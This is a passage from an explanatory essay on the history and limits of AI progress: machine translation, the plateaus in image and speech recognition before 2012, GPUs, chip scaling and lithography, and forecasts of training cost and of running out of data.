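That remedy needs text, and most of the world's 7,000 languages have very little. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Meta that accepts more than 1,600 languages. By their count, it understands only a little over 400 of them sufficiently well, up from about 200 for earlier models. Writing a language is harder than reading it. When they used the Bible to test translation from English into 1,560 languages, many existing models produced text that didn't remotely resemble the target language. The texts available for small languages are disproportionately religious or formal, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily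 cover everyday speech. This limit can be removed in principle, but somebody has to write or record the material, and for endangered languages few people can.

### What Bar-Hillel got right

Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, and writing that knowledge down by hand proved hopeless. He also warned in 1960 that smooth output with occasional errors would be poor work "in a misleading and soothing disguise", because readers would have few clues that anything was wrong. The Hunyuan team found accuracy errors in 56 percent of its earlier model's translations of 5,000 real-world samples, and noted that such errors rarely make the text less fluent. That was a small model, and the new version cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43 percent, but post-editors are still needed where mistakes have serious consequences.

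Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen," and he had imagined such a program himself. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or a combination of the two. In his 1960 survey he called the goal unattainable, but he also predicted that the MIT group would have to turn to machines that learn if it kept pursuing that goal. He thought his colleagues overestimated the usefulness of the statistics of text, which turned out to be the right thing for programs to learn from.

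His figure for storage was a good guess. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Storing them in 1960 would have taken about 93,000 of IBM's first disk drives, each larger than a household refrigerator.

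## Image and speech recognition: the plateau before 2012

By 2000, image and speech recognition programs learned from examples, as IBM's translation system had. But people still chose which features of a picture or sound the programs would learn from, and by about 2010 progress in both fields had slowed to small gains.

### The two plateaus

In object detection, a program has to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition with 20 kinds of object, such as buses and cats. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a program finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote that scores had plateaued, and that from 2010 to 2012 researchers had made small gains,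 mostly by combining existing systems or slightly varying successful ones. On the 2010 test, a widely used method called the deformable part model scored 33.4. The best system before theirs added several other techniques to that model and scored 40.4.

In speech, the usual test was Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers on an assigned topic. Programs were scored by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speakers said. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43 percent in 1995, 19.3 percent in 2000 and, on a different set of calls, 15.2 percent in 2004. The rate more than halved in five years, then fell by about a fifth in the next four. The paper still places the height of the older technology in 2004. The usual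 estimate of the human error rate was 4 percent.

Most vision systems counted the directions of edges in small blocks of a picture and passed the counts to a simple classifier. Speech systems similarly reduced each short slice of sound to a few dozen numbers, then used Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves, to estimate which sound the numbers matched. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain why Gaussian mixtures were inefficient. A few numbers are enough to describe the surface of a sphere, but covering that surface with bell curves takes a great many. Speech also has a simple underlying structure, because a small number of moving parts in the mouth and throat produce it.

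### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, thought that computer vision needed far more pictures. As a doctoral student she had assembled a set of 9,000 images and found that programs did better with larger and more varied data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Li then took about 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and set out to collect pictures of each. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could use so many images.

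Search engines could find the pictures, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, with three people looking at each of the 14 million images. When Li's team presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk.

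Li then turned part of the collection into a yearly competition with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC had fewer than 20,000 images in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). A program could make five guesses per picture, and it was wrong if none of them matched the label. The winners had error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. But according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody had entered a deep neural network, one with many layers, in either year. The disappointing results therefore reflected the methods people had tried more than what the data allowed.

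### Neural networks on graphics processors

An ordinary processor works through instructions largely one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), built for video games, computes many parts of the screen at once. The matrix multiplications in a neural network can also be split into parts and computed at the same time. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for running other kinds of programs on its GPUs. Investors saw little demand for it, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 percent by the end of 2008.

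Speech researchers were among the first to benefit. Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, describes how George Dahl, an intern from the University of Toronto, joined a Microsoft team in June 2010. Earlier deep networks for speech had learned to recognise the 30 or so basic sounds of English. The Microsoft team trained theirs on thousands of shorter fragments, more than many in the field thought a neural network could handle. The biggest network had 66 million connections and took about 20 days to train. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 18.5 percent on recorded phone calls, compared with 27.4 percent for a conventional system.

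Both figures are worse than IBM's 15.2 percent from 2004, but the Microsoft comparison used different recordings and simpler systems, which processed each call once and did not adjust for the speaker. It showed that the new component was much better than the old one in a basic system. Within a few years several laboratories reached 12 to 14 percent on Switchboard with much simpler systems than IBM's 2004 system, and by 2015 IBM had reached 8.0 percent.

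The image result came in October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a convolutional neural network. Yann LeCun had developed this kind of network around 1990 to read handwritten digits. It slides small filters across the picture and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, still had 60 million. According to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

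| Year | Winning error rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

By 2014 nearly every entry in the ImageNet contest was a deep network. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person misclassifies about 5 percent of the images, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

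At the 2012 workshop, researchers argued over whether the result would carry over to object detection. Girshick and colleagues tested this by proposing candidate regions with the same method as an earlier system, which had scored 35.1 on PASCAL VOC, and using a convolutional network to describe each region. They scored 50.2, and 53.7 after adding a step to correct the position of the boxes. PASCAL VOC had too few images to train such a network from scratch, so they trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on PASCAL's images. The adjustment added 8 points.

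### Data, compute or training methods

A shortage of labelled data is a good explanation for the plateau in image recognition but a poor one for speech. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 weights, a thousandth of AlexNet's, and even 1.2 million pictures were not enough to keep AlexNet from overfitting, or memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. In speech, the Microsoft team trained on a little over 300 hours of recordings, and collections of about that size had existed since the 1990s. More recordings did help later. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports that one design's error on Switchboard fell from 10.0 to 8.6 percent when its training data grew from 300 hours to 2,000. That gain is useful but small next to the Microsoft team's reduction of a third.

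Training methods mattered in both fields. AlexNet's units used the function max(0, x) instead of the smooth S-shaped curve of the 1980s. That curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit pushed to an extreme hardly learns, whereas max(0, x) has the same slope for every positive input. The change made training several times faster, and the Toronto team said they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. To reduce overfitting, they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. They also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture.

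None of these methods needed a new chip, but researchers needed fast chips to find out which ones mattered. For several years, many specialists believed that a deep network had to be built up one layer at a time before ordinary training could begin. Hinton and colleagues still recommended this for speech in 2012. AlexNet skipped this step the same year and started from random weights.

The argument that computing power was the limit rests on how long each training run took. Xiong and colleagues found that a GPU ran their speech networks 10 to 100 times faster than a 12-core processor. If AlexNet had trained a hundred times more slowly, it would have taken about a year and a half. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, had already concluded that ordinary processors could not handle large sets of detailed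 images.

Of the three, only compute was missing in both fields and arrived in both at about the same time. People are a possible confounder, since Hinton's Toronto group was involved in both breakthroughs. The plateaus would have ended in much the same way whether the cause was one group's persistence or more compute, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### The cost of failed experiments

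The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that, with the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive neural networks years earlier on existing supercomputers, and that those networks would have justified further spending. But finding the techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, which nobody would pay for. The techniques came when hardware was cheap enough for a group with almost no money to keep failing. On this account, the effects of methods and compute are hard to separate because progress in methods depended on access to compute.

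Competition from methods with human knowledge built in made the problem worse. When data and compute are scarce, these methods beat general ones that have to learn everything, so the general ones look useless, attract little research and continue to look useless. Speech recognition fits this pattern. Dong Yu of Microsoft told Chang that the field had dropped neural networks because improved Gaussian mixtures outperformed them on large vocabularies. In vision, the leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues around 2012 on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

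In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) puts more weight on the kind of hardware than on its price. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Convolutional networks and backpropagation both existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to matrix multiplication because they spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Builders of parallel computers in the 1980s mostly designed them for symbolic AI. A few companies and laboratories made chips for neural networks, but these chips lacked a consumer market to pay for the next version, which GPUs had because gamers bought them.

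The two accounts disagree about whether the breakthrough could have come earlier. If the trouble was the type of machine, a different decision by a chip maker could have brought it forward. Gwern thinks it could not have, and that even discovering backpropagation in the 1950s would have changed little. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared on other hardware. The best evidence for the hardware lottery is that it still happens. Capsule networks, a newer design for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that suit competing designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of the same effect for alternatives to today's language models.

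### Whether it could have come in 2002

AlexNet's two GPUs had a combined top speed of about 3 trillion operations a second, so its training took at most 1.5 × 10^18 operations. The fastest computer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, ran at about 36 trillion operations a second and could have done the same work in roughly half a day. But it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with about $500 for each of AlexNet's GPUs, and was used mainly to model the climate. A hundred failed experiments of this size would have occupied it for about seven weeks, to test a method most experts considered outdated.

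The pictures would have been harder to get in 2002, when Mechanical Turk did not exist and the web had far fewer photographs. A government could have paid many students to label them, but according to Understanding AI, the cost would have been enormous. A breakthrough in image recognition was therefore possible in 2002 but very unlikely.

An early breakthrough was more plausible in speech recognition than in image recognition, because the recordings already existed. Around 2000, a laboratory with a supercomputer and the methods of 2011 could probably have beaten Gaussian mixtures. The recordings and computing power would not have been enough without those methods, and the researchers who tried neural networks in the 1990s mostly stopped at a single hidden layer.

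A delay of two or three years is easier to establish. By the end of 2009, ImageNet was public, CUDA was three years old, and Scherer and Behnke had convolutional networks running on GPUs. Anyone could have entered such a network in the 2010 competition, so neglect caused that part of the plateau.

### What limited progress next

In May 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past results and predicted that programs would match people on Switchboard within a decade, probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. In October 2016 Xiong and colleagues reported a word error rate of 5.8 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers, using about the same 2,000 hours of training speech that IBM had used.

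Part of the surprise came from a change in the estimate of human error. The old figure of 4 percent went back to a "personal communication", and Xiong and colleagues had made a new measurement. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports that IBM then ran its own test with transcribers and got 5.1 percent, which would put Microsoft's system slightly behind people. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) describes parity on calls between friends and relatives as "a distant dream". *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) notes that the Switchboard test consists of only 40 conversations between native English speakers, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a system recognizes other speakers.

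Hardware was now the main limit on the networks. The Toronto team wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited AlexNet's size, and that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve it. Four years later, Microsoft's speech networks would have taken weeks or months to train on a single GPU, so the team had to spread the work over many servers to finish in one to three weeks.

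## The cost of computing power: clock speeds, chip-making and training budgets

Researchers moved neural networks to graphics chips a few years after ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster. A processor works in time with a clock. The clock speed of Intel's fastest chips for personal computers rose about 150-fold between 1989 and 2004, from 25 million ticks a second to 3.8 billion, but twenty years later it was only a little over 6 billion. This ceiling has held because it comes from the heat given off by transistors, the tiny electric switches on a chip.

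### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking transistors. IBM's memory chips then had details about 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, and Dennard's team projected shrinking them to fractions of a micron. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

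where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Dividing every dimension and the voltage by k divides C by k and V² by k², and it lets the transistor switch k times faster. Power per transistor therefore falls by k². Its area falls by k² too, so power per square millimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling, and it depends on the voltage coming down. The table shows one generation of shrinking, with k = 1.4.

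| | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Power per transistor | half | unchanged |
| Power per square millimetre | unchanged | doubled |

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recall in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that for thirty years, chip designers could count on the next generation of transistors to rescue their projects. The industry never followed the scaling rules exactly. The National Research Council's *Appendix E* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that power density kept rising even after voltages began to fall. Chips could tolerate the increase because they had started out cool.

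The chip company Rambus dates the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007, when makers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through it even below that. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to cut this current tenfold, because of the heat energy of the electrons. Cutting it 100,000-fold takes at least 0.3 volts. A chip with a much lower threshold would leak through billions of transistors that were supposed to be off, so the operating voltage stayed at around 1 volt. Spending more money does not get around this limit unless it goes toward cooling the chip or inventing a different kind of switch.

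Chip makers got around the limit by using more processors instead of faster ones. A slower clock allows a somewhat lower voltage. If two processors each run at half speed and 80 percent of the voltage, each uses 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 of the original power, so together they do the same work with 64 percent of the power. This helps only if the work can be divided into parts, as a neural network's can. Each of AlexNet's graphics chips did about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1,000 trillion, though on numbers with fewer bits, and its clock is less than a third faster. It also draws 700 watts, nearly three times as much as the older chip, and heat and power supply are now problems for whole buildings.

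### The optical limit that kept moving

Transistors kept shrinking far past the size at which experts had expected them to stop. Chip makers print circuits by optical lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people for a study of the firms that built these machines. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that the industry had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977.

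The predictions rested on a standard formula from optics for the smallest detail that a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k1 is a constant that depends on the lens and the coating. In the late 1970s experts took k1 to be 1.0 and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167. They thought wavelengths below about 0.24 microns would be hard to use, which gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

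A bigger lens would have helped, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and chip makers wanted it to be at least three times the resolution. With k1 at 1.0, the wavelength cancels out and the aperture cannot exceed 0.5/3, or 0.167, so the limit seemed to follow from the physics of light.

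| Situation | Aperture | k1 | Limit at a wavelength of 0.24 microns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Chip makers accept a depth of focus equal to the resolution | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| Better coatings and process control as well (laboratory) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The formula was always right, but people put the wrong numbers into it. The 0.167 came partly from machines that focused light with mirrors, which are hard to enlarge. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon soon made those lenses much larger than anyone had thought possible. Chip factories also learned to work with a thinner zone of sharp focus. Henderson argues that engineers had been improving one design for so long that they no longer noticed their assumptions about everything around it. The mistake was expensive, since IBM alone spent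 more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which was supposed to replace optical lithography.

When Henderson wrote, progress had slowed again and experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, three or four years away. They were wrong again, as optical machines went on to print the generation of chips that makers call 14 nanometres, or 0.014 microns, according to SemiWiki, although such names no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip. The formula does set a hard limit for a single exposure, because k1 cannot go below 0.25 and the aperture reaches only about 1.35, even with a film of water under the lens. With the 193-nanometre light that the industry eventually used, that limit is 36 nanometres, forty times finer than the forecast of the late 1970s. Chip makers got below it by printing one layer in several exposures, at extra cost. The successor, extreme ultraviolet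 light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, entered mass production only around 2019. Its machines sell for more than $120 million each, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*.

Physics sets the 60-millivolt limit that stopped clock speeds from rising, but it did not set the size of a lens or how long chipmakers were willing to wait. One way to judge whether a technical limit will hold is to check whether each number in its formula comes from physics or from conditions that could change.

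### Forecasts that training would cost too much

Forecasts of the cost of training AI also apply sound arithmetic to guesses, here about prices, budgets and growth. Most start from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed and multiplied that by the training time. The two methods agreed to within 10 percent for AlexNet. From 2012 to 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing about tenfold a year.

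OpenAI said that the trend could continue for several more years before cost limited it. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how many. Even with chips getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Carey guessed that no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government would stop at $200 billion, then 1 percent of the country's output. At that rate, companies would reach their limit around 2022 and the government by 2024.

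The best-known warning came from Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, who said in July 2019 that compute would keep growing but could not keep growing tenfold a year (VentureBeat, *Facebook VP*, 2019). Wired published an interview with Pesenti that December, *Facebook's Head of AI Says the Field Will Soon 'Hit the Wall'* (2019). Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes Pesenti's reasoning that a top experiment might cost seven figures but would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that".

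In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers and measured how error rates fell as compute rose. On ImageNet, the image test from 2012, the error rate stood at 11.5 percent with one guess per picture, whereas the winning entries in the ImageNet contest had five guesses. One of their two measures of compute implied that it had to grow as about the 14th power of the improvement. Getting from 11.5 to 5 percent would then take (11.5/5)^14, or about 100,000 times the compute, and raise the cost of a run from $1 million to $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stagnate. In a 2021 magazine version, quoted by Mind Matters (2021), they compared the carbon emissions of such a run to those of New York City in a month.

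The $100 billion figure depended mostly on the exponent. On the other measure, the best estimate of the exponent was 9, with a confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. An exponent of 9 would lower the figure to about $1.8 billion, and an exponent of 7 would lower it to about $340 million.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a January 2022 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend at the prices Google charged for its AI chips. A petaFLOPS-day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, cost about $450. On the trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would need about a million of these and cost $450 million. In May 2023 the cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson, $13 billion, and in June 2026 it would pass US GDP. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would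 pass US GDP in May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would also need every graphics chip in the world's data centres for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already.

### Wrong about the amount, right about the rate

The trend broke earlier than most people noticed. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings if the trend had continued. The table extends Lohn and Musser's figures and compares them with later models.

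| Model | Compute on the 3.4-month trend (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Trend too high by | Cost on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5 times | $9 million |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 | 90 times | $10 billion |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^26 | 900 times | $2.3 trillion |

So Pesenti was right that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year. But the nine-figure experiment has arrived. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the most expensive training run with a known estimate in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Companies also pay for much more compute than a single run uses. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.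 (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)

The slower pace was still very fast. Since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost of training 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest. Performance per dollar has improved faster than Lohn and Musser's main scenario assumed, rising about 49 percent a year for AI chips since 2023.

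The forecasters misjudged who would pay for compute. Carey based the $20 billion cap on what technology firms spent on research in 2017, when AI earned little money. Once chatbots and coding tools brought in revenue, investors treated compute as the basis for a business, and the industry's yearly capital spending on AI now approaches $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend less on scale and more on better algorithms and specialised uses. Algorithms did improve a great deal, but the compute used in the largest known training run still grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

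Nobody seems to have published an ImageNet error rate near 5 percent, and by 2023 the best was 8 or 9 percent. This fits the forecast of Thompson and colleagues, but mistakes in the test itself were also an obstacle. People who rechecked the test pictures found that at least 6 percent of the labels were wrong, so a program with an error rate of 5 percent would have to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes. Laboratories also lost interest in the test and spent their money on language models.

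### When spending meets the size of the economy

Bigger budgets have an obvious limit, because a company's spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Suppose spending is C today and grows by a factor g each year, while the economy grows by a factor h. It reaches a share s of national output Y after

t = ln(sY/C) / ln(g/h) years.

Anthropic's compute bill makes a good example. Epoch AI puts it at close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. US output is about $32 trillion and grows by about 5 percent a year before inflation. One percent of it, Carey's cap for a government, is $320 billion, so

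t = ln(320/40) / ln(4/1.05) = 2.08 / 1.34 ≈ 1.6 years.

A single company's compute bill would pass 1 percent of American output in early 2028, and all of it in 2031, which will not happen. At its peak NASA spent $4.5 billion a year in an economy of $815 billion, or about 0.55 percent. (Lohn and Musser give 2.2 percent for the Apollo programme, which appears to be its share of the federal budget.)

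The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting amount. If the bill were a tenth as large, the crossing would come only 1.7 years later. If it doubled each year, the 1 percent mark would move to late 2029. Lohn and Musser used reasonable prices, but their date of June 2026 was wrong because they extended a growth rate that, as they suspected, had already ended.

Growth therefore has to slow within a few years, but sources disagree about how soon and by how much. AI laboratories have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of them in 2025, and when that share stops rising, their growth will depend on total production. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that speeding up production much further would require dramatic economic changes. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online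 essay, argues that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding cannot sustain the pace, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this source of growth is also close to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better methods appear in the meantime, and that leading models will reach that length around 2027.

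### Power, chips and the speed of signals

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, examined whether the physical supplies for much larger training runs could exist by 2030 if somebody were willing to pay for them. It estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow.

| Input | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
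| Electricity spread over several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the closest of these to a hard limit. Each training step has to pass through the network's layers in order, and sending signals between chips takes time. Processing more text in each step helps only up to a point. Beyond that, further training takes more steps, which have to run one after another and fit into a few months.

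Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4, was likely to be feasible by 2030 and that electricity would probably be the first limit. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, shorter number formats to halve the energy used, and training to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would limit the increase in power to about 200-fold, or 6 gigawatts. That is a little over 1 percent of what American power stations produce on average, but delivering it to a few places quickly would be difficult because large plants take three to five years to build. In a joint 2025 study with EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, Epoch AI gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

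Growth so far is compatible with that forecast. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran for nine months at a third of its top speed, it would complete about 1.2 × 10^28 operations, more than 20 times the number used to train Grok 4 but about a seventeenth of the 2030 figure. Since August 2024 the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace it would grow 17-fold in under two and a half years. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of the group's posts, forecasts no meaningfully larger data centre until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend.

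### China's shortage of chips

The main limit on computing power differs between countries. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* describes how an ageing grid makes companies in the United States wait years for new electricity, while China's data centres have cheap and plentiful power. China lacks the chips to use that power. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of Colossus 2's. The site's 170 megawatts come to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times what the largest American sites need.

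American export rules are a large part of the reason. A government could change them in a day, but Chinese production would still lag behind. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026, and expects Chinese factories to narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028. By then Huawei's processors will increasingly be the weakness, because Nvidia's chips will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times.

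Huawei's processors lag because of lithography. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and Dutch export controls keep them out of China, so Huawei has to use chips made with older processes. Huawei plans to get more performance from them by stacking layers of circuits, and Epoch AI expects the first AI chip built this way in 2030.

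## Training data: forecasts that text would run out

Epoch AI examined four inputs to the training runs of 2030, and its estimates for data had by far the widest range, with the upper estimate more than 3,000 times the lower one. Nobody knows exactly how much text people have put online, and forecasters have had to revise their estimates of how much of it a model can use.

### Why larger models need more text

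A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, so doubling one means halving the other. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, a bigger model shrinks the term A/N^α and more text shrinks B/D^β. The best split is the point where moving a little more compute from one to the other no longer helps. Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, and substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

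D = √(20C/6)

A model that follows this rule is called compute-optimal. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text.

Many earlier models were trained on far too little text for their size. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using similar compute because it was trained on four times as much text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, calculated that by Chinchilla's scaling rule an existing model with 530 billion parameters should have been trained on 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text.

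### A forecast that good text would run out in 2024

The best-known warning came from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that the largest training datasets would catch up with the stock of high-quality text in mid-2024, with a 90 percent interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Low-quality text would last until 2032 if datasets kept growing at their past rate, or until about 2040 if the supply of compute limited their growth.

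High-quality text meant the kinds of text developers then chose to train on, mostly books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages filtered by some signal, such as Reddit votes. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text existed in digitised books, papers and public code. It assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset, which gave a total stock of about 9 trillion words. The largest dataset in use already had 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size about every 16 months, while the stock grew by 4 or 5 percent a year.

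The team called its own assumptions unrealistic because they left out any major advance in data efficiency. In an internal poll, its members estimated only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The date spread more widely than the caveat. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo found that Stanford University's AI Index had repeated the forecast as a warning that high-quality text would probably run out that year.

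Training text did not run out. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Llama 3's training set was larger than the whole stock of high-quality text estimated in the 2022 forecast, roughly 10 trillion tokens.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain what their 2022 forecast had missed. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than curated collections of books and papers, and including them made the stock of text about five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the usable supply by another two to five. Together these changes raise the earlier estimate of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, near the new central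 estimate of 300 trillion. The 2022 forecast was wrong for much the same reason as Hubbert's, because it counted only what people knew how to use that year.

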